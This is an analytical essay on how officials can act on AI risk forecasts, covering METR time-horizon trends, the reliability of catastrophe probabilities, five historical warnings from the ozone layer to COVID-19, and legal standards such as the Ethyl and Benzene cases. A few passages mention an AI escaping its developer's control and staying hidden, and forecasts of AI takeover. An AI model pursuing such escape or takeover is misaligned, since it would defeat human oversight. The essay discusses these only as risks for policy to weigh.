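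With a four-month doubling time, a month-long horizon would be 16 months away, five months away or already in the past, depending on which estimate of the current horizon is used. The measurement is still useful to a legislator who hears a campaigner truthfully quote the highest estimate and a lobbyist the lowest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives GPT-5's horizon as about three hours in August 2025. Even the lowest estimate, 11 hours, is more than three times as long, which is compatible with growth at least as fast as the old seven-month trend. The estimates are too far apart to show whether progress has accelerated. Lee raises the same doubt about Claude Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour estimate had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein had warned people that "extremely noisy" was meant literally.

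### From software tasks to dangerous work

Naam mainly objects that the whole curve measures the wrong thing. He compares it with records of how AI performs on real research tasks inside two companies. He calculates that the horizon at an 80% success rate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from the benchmark are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every four months, real work would lag the benchmark by about 20 months, but Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

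OpenAI's own figures suggest a less gloomy reading. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so at these low success rates, their horizon on real work more than doubled in seven months. Naam's result can also be true, because agents may be getting better at long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones. Neither reading is secure, because OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the task lengths.

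Models also performed well below their benchmark results in other tests of real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong tested six models on work from her employer, the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for employees, including the two that lead its own index of capabilities. METR's November update also included open-ended tasks in which models had to design new tests for AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

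Growth in the length of projects that AI agents can complete is stronger evidence of some dangers than of others. METR's June 2026 progress report found that agents could complete projects that take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to check, as it is in searching for security flaws. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. A hacker can check at once whether an exploit works, so the ability to complete longer projects of this kind is fairly direct evidence about cyberattacks. It is weaker evidence that a model could escape its developer's control and stay hidden, which would require the abilities that METR found to be much weaker. An official who planned to take a costly measure once agents could complete month-long projects would need to explain which danger she expected at that point, and why she chose a month rather than a week or a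 year.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated progress on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025. In 2026 the institute again concluded from recent results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

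People who follow the field closely have also underestimated AI progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. A month later she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. Another group used data up to April 2026 to forecast models' no-CoT time horizon, the length of task they can do without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that the horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*.

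Some projections of AI progress have been too fast, and others too slow. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described how AI might automate its own development and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Its authors later graded the scenario and found that it was running ahead of events. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had taken seriously the arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached about two hours and 17 minutes that month. Greenblatt then underestimated progress, expecting AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this was well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic.

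The assessment of a forecast can also change quickly. Commenters in a forum thread, *tdko's Shortform* (2025), compared GPT-5 with a curve from *AI 2027*, which projected a four-hour time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of 2025. GPT-5's time horizon was 25 minutes, and one commenter called this strong evidence against the curve. But Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, so on this measure the curve was only a few months early.

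The newest grades of the scenario point in opposite directions, but they assess different predictions. In November 2026 Naam judged that the original scenario's prediction for the length of real tasks AI could do was more than 100 times too high. The same month, Mowshowitz read METR's findings at Anthropic as showing that the speed of research was several months ahead of the scenario. If both are right, AI can speed up research considerably while failing at most long tasks, and a forecaster can get an intermediate step badly wrong and still be right about the outcome. That should reduce confidence both in arguments that a low score on real tasks rules out rapid progress and in arguments that a high benchmark score guarantees it.

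This record suggests that a forecaster's range should extend well above and below the central estimate. An official who corrects for past underestimates by always choosing the fastest curve will sometimes act too soon. The record does not yield an error rate, because people are more likely to revisit a forecast that failed in an interesting way, and many of these forecasts concern the same few models.

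### Whether anyone can estimate the chance of catastrophe

A month-long horizon is a capability, and to apply the cost–loss rule an official also needs the probability that this capability leads to disaster. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody can supply a usable figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider how people can justify a probability. An insurer can use records of many similar drivers, and an engineer can sometimes use a well-tested theory, but nobody has such records or such a theory for human extinction by AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they think putting a number on it has made it look more precise than it is. A good record in forecasting elections or wars doesn't help much, because it doesn't show that a forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

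Forecasts of AI capabilities are much easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.01%. After 50 years without a catastrophe, the evidence would favour the second forecaster by only about 1.6 to 1, although their estimates differ by a factor of 100. By contrast, a time horizon that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold in a year, while one that doubles every seven months grows about threefold. Even METR's noisy measurements are usually precise enough to distinguish these rates, provided the test includes long enough tasks.

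Even an unreliable range of forecasts may help to rank measures. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Suppose, for illustration, that these were the lowest and highest credible chances of a $10 trillion disaster.

| Measure | Cost | Share of loss averted | Value at 0.38% | Value at 3% |
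|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | $100 million | 1% | $380 million | $3 billion |
| Delaying a model | $50 billion | 50% | $19 billion | $150 billion |
| Long ban | $500 billion | 60% | $23 billion | $180 billion |

The tests are worth their cost at both ends of the range, and the ban isn't worth its cost at either end. Only the decision about the delay depends on who is right. The reply therefore works for the tests and the ban but fails for the delay, which people are most likely to argue about. It also needs a range that most people accept. The concerned group in the institute's later exercise gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which would make even the ban worth its cost.

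Another reply is that an official who refuses to estimate a probability still makes an implicit estimate. If she accepts the other figures in the table and lets the company release its model, she is acting as though the chance of disaster were below 1%. She would do better to state that figure so that other people could challenge it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that does not rest on controversial beliefs, and they count a guess about extinction as such a belief. On this view, an official can decline to act because she lacks that kind of justification, without estimating that the probability is low. People can accept or reject this principle about the burden of proof without any view about AI. But it does not make the risk smaller, and the people exposed to the risk may feel that the government owes them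 a justification too. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible, and process rules and better defences fit that description far more easily than a pause does.

Public forecasts often combine a prediction about capabilities with a prediction of catastrophe, so that people who find one credible also come to believe the other. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, with a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months, and wants a pause. By the end of 2027, anyone will be able to check whether progress was that rapid. If it was, people will have good reason to take his next forecast of capabilities seriously. But if there has been no takeover, they will not know whether he overestimated the danger or they were lucky.

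## Five earlier warnings and what was done about them

A forecast of catastrophe becomes even harder to judge once people act on it. If no disaster follows, their actions may have prevented it, or the danger may never have been real. In most of the five cases below, later evidence shows fairly well whether the danger was real, so we can ask what people knew at the time and why they decided as they did.

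### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would thin the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. Molina and Rowland reasoned that ultraviolet light there would break off chlorine atoms, which would destroy ozone in two steps:

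Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

James Lovelock had already found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, and chemists could measure the ozone-destroying reactions in a laboratory, but nobody had observed any loss of ozone in the atmosphere. By 1976 balloon flights had found CFCs in the stratosphere, and the US National Academy of Sciences judged that the evidence supported the theory that CFCs deplete ozone. In 1978 the US government banned most uses of CFCs as aerosol propellants, although the loss of ozone was still only a prediction.

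The ban cost little because manufacturers could switch to other propellants, pump sprays or roll-ons, and many shoppers had already given up CFC sprays. The government did not impose similar limits on refrigeration and air conditioning, where substitutes were harder to find. This is consistent with the cost–loss rule, since the same evidence can justify a cheap measure without justifying an expensive one.

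The case for going further then seemed to weaken. As chemists measured the reactions better, their estimate of the eventual global ozone loss fell from 15–18% in the late 1970s to 5–9% in the early 1980s. But in May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their Halley station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. NASA confirmed the loss from satellite data the next year.

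The 1974 theory had not predicted this hole. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed in 1986 that reactions on cloud particles in the very cold polar stratosphere were turning chlorine into a form that attacks ozone, while other scientists suspected changes in the winds. Research flights in August and September 1987 found high levels of chlorine monoxide (ClO) where ozone was low, which was strong evidence that chlorine was the cause. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September, before the scientists had published those results, and agreed to cut their use of the main CFCs roughly in half by the end of the century. They acted on a measured loss whose cause was still in dispute, and on the 1974 theory, which had predicted a slower, global loss.

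It is uncertain how much the hole persuaded them. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down its influence because nobody could explain the hole at the time. The chemical company DuPont had also begun to support international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. The treaty allowed governments to revise the limits as evidence arrived, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs.

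### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976, laboratories identified an unfamiliar flu virus in army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It was similar to the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests showed that it had spread from person to person and infected more than 200 recruits. Krause (2006) recalls in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that the illness was reportedly mild, apart from one or two deaths. Investigators looked for the virus in the surrounding communities and found only ordinary flu.

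*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is the fullest insiders' account. David Sencer directed the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended the programme and lost his job after it failed, so he had reasons to defend the decision. On 10 March 1976 an advisory committee concluded that a pandemic was possible. People under 50 had no antibodies to the virus, and for once there was time to make a vaccine before the flu season. The health secretary received a memo with the argument that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths.

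The programme had a budget of $137 million. President Gerald Ford consulted a group of scientists and then announced the programme alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, rivals who had each developed a polio vaccine. Four congressional committees approved it. Memories of the 1918 flu pandemic probably also helped it win support. The CDC had deliberately played down the comparison with 1918, but a member of the health secretary's staff raised it in a memo to the White House.

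The programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, and the pandemic never came. Doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, in vaccinated people, and officials stopped the programme on 16 December. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would be about 450 cases. Later research on flu vaccines and the syndrome has had inconsistent results. Sencer and Millar think it remains unclear whether the vaccine caused the cases, but the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the evidence favoured a causal link for the 1976 vaccine.

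Officials had treated ordering the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision. They had to order quickly because manufacturers were about to slaughter the roosters that fertilised the eggs used to grow the vaccine, but the injections did not have to follow the same schedule. One committee member proposed stockpiling the vaccine until the virus reappeared. Kilbourne (2006), in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, still defends his insistence on immediate vaccination. Flu can spread faster than a vaccination campaign, and at 4.5 million people a week, vaccinating the whole country would have taken almost a year. But when the injections began in October, eight months of surveillance had found no spread beyond the base. A stockpile with an agreed trigger for its use, perhaps with early doses for people at high risk, would have exposed far fewer people to the vaccine's side effects.

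A smaller mistake about liability also did damage. In January the CDC had proposed a law to compensate people harmed by recommended vaccines, and an official returned the proposal with the note "This is not a problem." Later that year the manufacturers refused to release the swine flu vaccine until the government took on their liability. Sencer and Millar think the refusal convinced the public that something was wrong with the vaccine.

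### The year 2000 date fault

Many computer programs stored years as two digits. In 1999 such a program could calculate the age of somebody born in 1960 as 99 − 60 = 39, but in 2000 it would get 0 − 60 = −60. Anyone could look for the fault by setting a clock forward, and Chrysler did so at an assembly plant in 1997. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) reports that the plant's security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. When Hawaiian Electric tested its system, "it just stopped working," an analyst told The Christian Science Monitor (*Early birds fix the bug*).

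These tests proved that the fault existed, but they were a poor guide to how much damage it would do. Kraft, the food company, tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and roughly three of those (4%) had a problem. Kraft still counted every controller as critical, because a single failure would force it to stop a production line.

Auditors did much to turn the warnings into spending. By 1997, Thomas reports, most audit firms had told their clients that they might not be able to approve their accounts if essential systems were not ready. The United States spent about $100 billion, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). When the date came, there were hundreds of faults but no serious disruption. The committee judged the spending justified by what people knew in 1998 and early 1999. But it also recorded that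 the expected failure rate for chips built into machinery fell from 2–3% in that period to 0.001% after tests in late 1999.

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, published his doubts before the outcome was known. In July 1998 he had put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5% and the chance of no measurable damage to the economy at 20%. His university then checked the systems in its departments and colleges. On 11 December, Anderson (1999) reported in *The Millennium Bug* that none of the faults it found would have seriously affected the university, even if ignored. If an electronic door lock failed, for instance, somebody could fit an ordinary one in half an hour. He still thought a large company or a bank might fail.

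*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) argues that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted and that, outside a few critical systems, organisations should have waited and repaired what broke. Italy's coordinating body did not meet until February 1999, yet Italy had no serious trouble. A leading consultancy had expected about a third of all failures to occur during 1999, but no critical system was reported to have failed that year. Quiggin, an economist, had made his case in newspapers before 2000, so he is not relying only on hindsight.

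Defenders of the spending reply that countries that started late copied other countries' repairs and did much of their work in the last two months of 1999. Multinational companies also fixed equipment abroad. Martyn Thomas, who had led the accountancy firm Deloitte's international work on the problem, describes harm from a system nobody had fixed. He writes in the Gulf Times that a medical test began to give wrong results in January 2000, so women at high risk were told they needed no further tests.

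The research company International Data Corporation took a middle position. It estimated that the world had overspent by $70 billion, Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald. That is about a fifth of the $320 billion the company estimated was spent in total, and much less than Quiggin's "most". The head of New Zealand's readiness commission rejected even this figure because the company had based it on a comparison with less computerised countries such as Bulgaria and Vietnam.

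A proper audit might have narrowed the dispute, but Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* found that no government, private or academic body had done one. Members of a House subcommittee cited heavy spending by private companies as one reason to conclude that federal spending had been necessary, according to Computerworld's *Congress* (2000). Private spending is weak evidence for that conclusion, because companies were also afraid of being sued. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

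### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004, 270 experts spent eight days in Baton Rouge working through an imaginary hurricane striking New Orleans. The project cost $1 million, according to the Sun Journal (2005). Mother Jones' *Remembering Hurricane Pam* (2005) describes a scenario in which water came over the levees, more than a million people left, and some 60,000 died. Other estimates of the deaths ran from 25,000 to 100,000. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months after the exercise and killed more than 1,500 people, according to the Senate report *Hurricane Katrina*.

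The Pam exercise correctly predicted the kind of disaster but greatly overestimated the number of deaths. Its designers chose a slow storm because slow storms push up more water. *Hurricane Pam Exercise* reports that they did not expect the levees to break, but many did in Katrina. The exercise was much more useful for finding out what the city would need, such as shelters and rescue boats, than as a forecast.

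Local planners began asking for money for a storm response drill after a hurricane narrowly missed New Orleans in 1998, and the funding took five years to arrive. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports that cutbacks then led them to leave out evacuation planning and simulate a weaker storm. A follow-up session was delayed until July 2005, a month before Katrina. The head of the federal emergency agency, the governor of Louisiana and the mayor of New Orleans did not take part. One official told the Sun Journal he was almost sure the report had never reached the White House.

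So Pam mostly persuaded people who already worried about hurricanes, and few of them controlled large budgets. State and local officials maintain that they saved lives by using some of its ideas. *Hurricane Katrina* found that the exercise had warned officials at every level, which made their lack of preparation harder to excuse. Officials could not have rebuilt the levees in 13 months, but they could have arranged buses for people without cars.

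### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published Report 9, a model of the COVID-19 epidemic. They estimated that without any controls or changes in behaviour the virus would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Isolating the sick and protecting the elderly would halve the deaths, but Britain would still need at least eight times as many intensive-care beds as it had.

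The model was complicated, but simple multiplication comes close to its result. It projected that 81% of people would catch the virus, and assumed that about 0.9% of those infected would die. In a population of 65 million,

65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000

Report 9 took its death rate from patients in China and elsewhere, so it depended on harm that had already happened. Italy had reported more than 2,000 deaths. Ferguson and colleagues said they had concluded only in the previous few days that Britain needed stricter measures, after Italian and British data raised their estimates of how many patients would need intensive care.

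On the day of publication, Boris Johnson, the prime minister, asked people to avoid all non-essential contact, and a week later he ordered them to stay at home. The White House also issued guidelines on 16 March. Ministers had seen the hospitals in northern Italy on television, and their advisers knew of the Imperial results before publication, so the report's effect is hard to isolate. It probably helped by using deaths abroad to estimate how many people could die in Britain.

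The British economy shrank by about a tenth in 2020, but some of that would have happened without a lockdown order because people would have stayed at home to some extent anyway. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found in American phone data that visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points and that legal restrictions explained only seven of them. Nobody can check the projection of 510,000 deaths against what happened, because it assumed that people would not change their behaviour. The UK's official inquiry concluded in 2025 that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, but this estimate also comes from a model.

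### Why successful prevention looks like a false alarm

*The last word on Y2K* (Arthur, 2000) tells a story about the German town of Hamelin, which hires rat preventers at great expense before the year 1000. No rats appear, and the town's leaders are ashamed of having been frightened. But they have learned very little, because they would have seen no rats whether the preventers had worked or there had never been a threat.

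If an official thinks a danger has a 50% chance of being real, and she takes a measure that would stop a real one nine times in ten, then seeing no harm should lower her estimate only to 47%. If she had done nothing, and a real danger would certainly have caused harm, the absence of harm would have shown that the danger was not real.

She can learn more by looking beyond the outcome. The swine flu vaccine cannot have prevented a pandemic, because the virus had disappeared months before anyone was vaccinated. Places that did not act can serve as a comparison, as Italy does for the year 2000 computer problem, provided that they did not benefit from precautions taken elsewhere. For the ozone layer, scientists can measure the cause directly. The total amount of ozone-destroying gases in the lower atmosphere peaked between 1992 and 1994 and has slowly declined since, and scientists can use the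 chemistry to predict what would have happened had it kept rising.

The best evidence usually has to be planned before the measure takes effect. A company repairing its software in 1999 could have kept an unrepaired copy and run it on data from January 2000 to see what broke. Similarly, an AI developer that adds safeguards to a model could record the dangerous requests they block and have testers find out how much the model would have helped without them. Otherwise, if a year passes without an attack, supporters will conclude that the safeguards worked and critics will conclude that they were unnecessary.

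Because prevention is hard to judge, people can do too much of it as well as too little. American voters did not detectably reward presidents for disaster preparedness, but Quiggin thinks managers in the 1990s had an incentive to overspend on Y2K repairs. A manager who skipped the repairs risked blame and a lawsuit if anything failed, while one who overspent could credit the repairs for the quiet New Year. The date was fixed, and everyone knew who was responsible for which system. When a flood may come in any decade and several governments share the blame, officials can more easily leave the work to somebody else.

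### Whether false alarms weaken later responses

Tornado warnings provide some of the best data on false alarms because forecasters issue so many of them. In 2008, 75% of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings were false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) noted that earlier research had found little evidence that false alarms make people ignore warnings. They compared tornadoes since 1986 in areas with different false-alarm rates, controlling for other influences on casualties. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more.

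They counted casualties but did not observe whether people took shelter, so they had to infer the reason for the difference. Later surveys have given mixed results. In one, people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, but their beliefs about the local false-alarm rate were unrelated to the real rate, which is odd if the cause is conscious distrust. In surveys across the southeastern states, neither the real false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action, and residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

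False alarms may therefore weaken responses to tornado warnings, but the size of the effect is uncertain. It is even less certain for warnings that are rare and expensive to act on. A family that shelters in a bathroom loses half an hour and will hear another warning before long. A mistaken pause on an AI model could cost billions of dollars, and its opponents would remind legislators of it for years. Still, a 75% false-alarm rate does not mean that forecasters warn too often, because the time lost to sheltering is minor compared with the deaths it can prevent.

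A warning may also work better if it includes a probability. An economic analysis of tornado warnings estimated that probabilistic warnings would bring almost twice the net benefit of yes-or-no warnings, because people could adjust their response to the risk. If officials in 1976 had announced that a pandemic was possible but fairly unlikely, it would have been less embarrassing when none occurred.

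### What separates the cases

The table divides the ozone case in two, because the evidence and the cost differed so much between the American ban and the treaty.

| Case | Checkable mechanism | Cheap measure | Measured sign | Trusted body | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC sprays, 1978 | Yes | Yes | CFCs in the stratosphere, but no ozone loss | National Academy of Sciences | Ban on most uses |
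| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes in general, not yet for the hole | Substitutes expected | Ozone loss over Antarctica | International scientific assessments | Treaty to halve use |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Partly | Yes | Spread within one army base | CDC, Salk and Sabin | 45 million vaccinated |
| Year 2000 | Yes | No | Failures in clock tests | Auditors and regulators | About $100 billion spent in the US |
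| Hurricane Pam, 2004 | Yes | For evacuation, not for levees | A near miss in 1998 | None with authority over the budgets | Unfinished plans |
| Report 9, 2020 | Yes | No | Deaths in other countries | The government's own advisers | Lockdown in Britain within a week |

Action was easier when the measure was cheap, but this was not essential, since governments and companies spent enormous sums on the year 2000 fault and COVID-19. Both dangers either had a date or were visibly getting closer. The Hurricane Pam exercise differed most clearly from the other warnings in that nobody who controlled the money had to respond to it. The experts in Baton Rouge could only write a plan and had no power like that of auditors, who could refuse to approve a company's accounts.

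Not all of these features made the warnings more accurate. The measure against swine flu was cheap and its advocates were highly trusted, yet swine flu was the clearest false alarm of the five. Trust and low cost mostly help to persuade people, although low cost also reduces the evidence needed to justify a measure. A checkable mechanism and a measured sign are better evidence of whether the danger is real, and officials in 1976 had no sign that the virus was spreading outside the base. Tests of AI models on simulated networks are most like Chrysler's test with the clock. They show convincingly that something can happen, but not how much damage it would do or how easily people could repair it.

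Five cases cannot establish any of this firmly. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations do not appear in the table. Even if the cases were a random sample, finding that four of five warnings led to major action would be compatible with a true rate from 28% to over 99%. The sample is also far from random, because people remember a warning if a disaster followed or if the response was expensive. Expert warnings that nobody acted on and that no harm followed usually left no inquiry or Senate report. Anyone who wants to know how often such warnings are right would have to start listing them now, before the outcomes are known.

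## What the law requires of regulators who act before harm

A regulator who restricts a product because of an expert warning can expect the product's makers to sue. The judges will ask whether the agency had the evidence that the relevant statute requires, and some statutes require much more than others.

### Lead in petrol

Refiners had added lead to petrol since 1923 to make engines run better. In 1970 Congress let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control or prohibit any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce lead over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. Refiners and makers of lead additives sued.

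Both sides accepted that lead is poisonous in large amounts, and cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food and old paint, and a blood test could not show its source. Almost everyone breathed some lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. Emissions had been at their then-current levels for at most 20 years, and the damage might take a lifetime to appear.

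The EPA therefore combined several kinds of incomplete evidence. It calculated how much lead in the air would raise an average person's blood lead to 40 micrograms per 100 grams, a level it treated as a warning sign. It also used studies of city residents and two laboratory experiments on people, in which the amount of lead absorbed closely matched the calculations.

A panel of judges overturned the EPA's rule limiting lead in gasoline. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the panel required a factual finding that lead from cars caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population. The full court reversed the panel five to four, holding in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) that "endanger" does not require actual harm, since a hurricane can endanger a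 town and then miss it.

The majority also rejected the argument that harm must be probable. It thought that a small risk of a great harm could be as much of a danger as a large risk of a small one, which is also why the cost–loss rule multiplies p by L. An agency could draw conclusions from trends, preliminary data and theoretical projections, though not from "hunches or wild guesses". Under a statute with similar wording, a careful capability test would probably count as evidence, but the agency would still have to explain how the capability could lead to harm.

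The Ethyl Corporation argued that lead from petrol had to be dangerous by itself before regulators could restrict it. The judges answered with an example in which air and food each add 30 micrograms to a person's blood lead level. Neither amount would be a threat alone, but the total of 60 would be. An AI developer might argue that its new model adds little to the danger from existing ones. The court's reasoning would let a regulator consider the total danger if the statute were equally broad.

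The D.C. Circuit added that it might well have upheld a decision *not* to regulate lead on the same evidence. It decided only that the law allowed the EPA to act, so the agency still had to judge whether acting was wise.

### Benzene at work

Four years later, the Supreme Court was much less willing to let an agency act on incomplete evidence. Benzene, a chemical in petrol and solvents, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case.

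OSHA had little evidence about exposures at or below the old limit. A Dow Chemical study had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 would have been normal, but all three had probably worked with other chemicals that might cause cancer. OSHA relied instead on a general policy. It assumed that no amount of a cancer-causing chemical was safe, since nobody had proved otherwise, and chose the lowest limit that industry could achieve. Companies would have had to spend about $266 million on equipment and roughly $200 million on first-year running costs, or about $13,000 for each of the 35,000 workers whose exposure the rule would have reduced.

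Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a "safe" workplace need not be free of all risk. Before OSHA could set a standard, it had to find a *significant risk* that the standard would reduce. He thought a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. These figures differ by a factor of a million, which leaves agencies plenty of room for judgement.

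Stevens also wrote that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that exposure at the old limit posed a significant risk. If a one-in-a-thousand chance of death is significant, the agency has to be more than 50% sure that the chance is at least that high. It does not have to show that a worker is more likely than not to get cancer. Only three of the nine justices signed the part of the opinion with this burden of proof and the numerical example. Justice Lewis Powell was the fourth vote to require a finding of significant risk, and Justice William Rehnquist voted against the limit because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally let the agency make a legislative choice.

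Applying this standard to AI would be difficult. The official in an earlier example thought there was a 20% chance that a model was dangerous, and a 4% chance of disaster if it was, for an overall chance of 0.8%. Under the cost–loss rule, she was right to delay the release. A court might agree that 0.8% is a significant risk, since it is eight in a thousand. Or it might instead ask whether the model was more likely than not to be dangerous, and rule against her. She should explain in her written decision why the overall figure is the relevant one.

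OSHA might have won if it had estimated the risk. An industry witness calculated that exposures under the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that would be a risk of about one in 2,000 per worker, not far from Stevens's one in a thousand. OSHA rejected this estimate but did not offer its own. Stevens did not require an exact probability or scientific certainty, and he would have let the agency use cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported. In 1987 OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million, this time with an estimate of the risk.

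The Supreme Court was interpreting one statute, and Stevens noted that Congress had sometimes required companies to prove that a toxic substance was safe. Congress could do the same for AI models, as Druzin and colleagues want, but an agency can't assume that Congress has already done so.

### After the end of Chevron deference

In the leaded gasoline case, the judges gave "great deference" to the EPA's interpretation of "will endanger". The Supreme Court made similar deference a general rule in *Chevron* (1984), which required courts to accept any reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute by the agency in charge of it. The Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still draw on the agency's interpretation.

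The decision left in place the courts' deference to an agency's findings of fact and choices of policy. Suppose Congress lets an agency delay any AI model that "endangers the public", and the agency delays one that could help criminals attack hospitals. The developer argues that a model does not endanger anyone if a criminal has to misuse it first. That is a question about the meaning of the law, and before 2024 the agency would have won if its interpretation was reasonable. Now it has to persuade the judges that its interpretation is the best one. But if the developer argues that the simulated hospital network used to test the model was unrealistic, the dispute is about evidence, and the judges should still give the agency considerable leeway.

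Congress can also explicitly let an agency define a term, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) suggests that Congress may respond to the ruling by delegating more explicitly or writing more specific laws, while agencies may avoid expansive interpretations. More specific wording would make an AI law go out of date sooner.

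A recent dispute over climate change shows how much can depend on a regulator's legal authority. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to regulate pollution from new vehicles if it "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare" (quoted in the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation*, 2026). The EPA concluded in 2009 that greenhouse gases met that test, but withdrew the conclusion in February 2026. Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) describes the reasons for the withdrawal as primarily legal. The EPA argued that the Act gives it no power to set vehicle standards to address global climate change, citing *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance.

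The EPA also argued that emissions from new American vehicles were too small to endanger anyone, and that regulating them was costly and futile, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Opponents of a pause on AI in one country similarly argue that it would be ineffective. Health and environmental groups have challenged the withdrawal in court. Whatever the result, an agency that used an old, general law to pause AI development could expect to face the major questions argument too, and better test results would not help the agency answer it.

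### Precaution in European law

European Union law has a general precautionary principle, which the European Commission explained in a communication in February 2000. Officials may use it when a scientific evaluation has identified a possible danger but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Their measures should be proportionate and consistent with earlier ones, and they should first examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. They should review the measures as new evidence arrives, and may require a company to produce that evidence. This principle is much more moderate than the strong one that Sunstein attacked.

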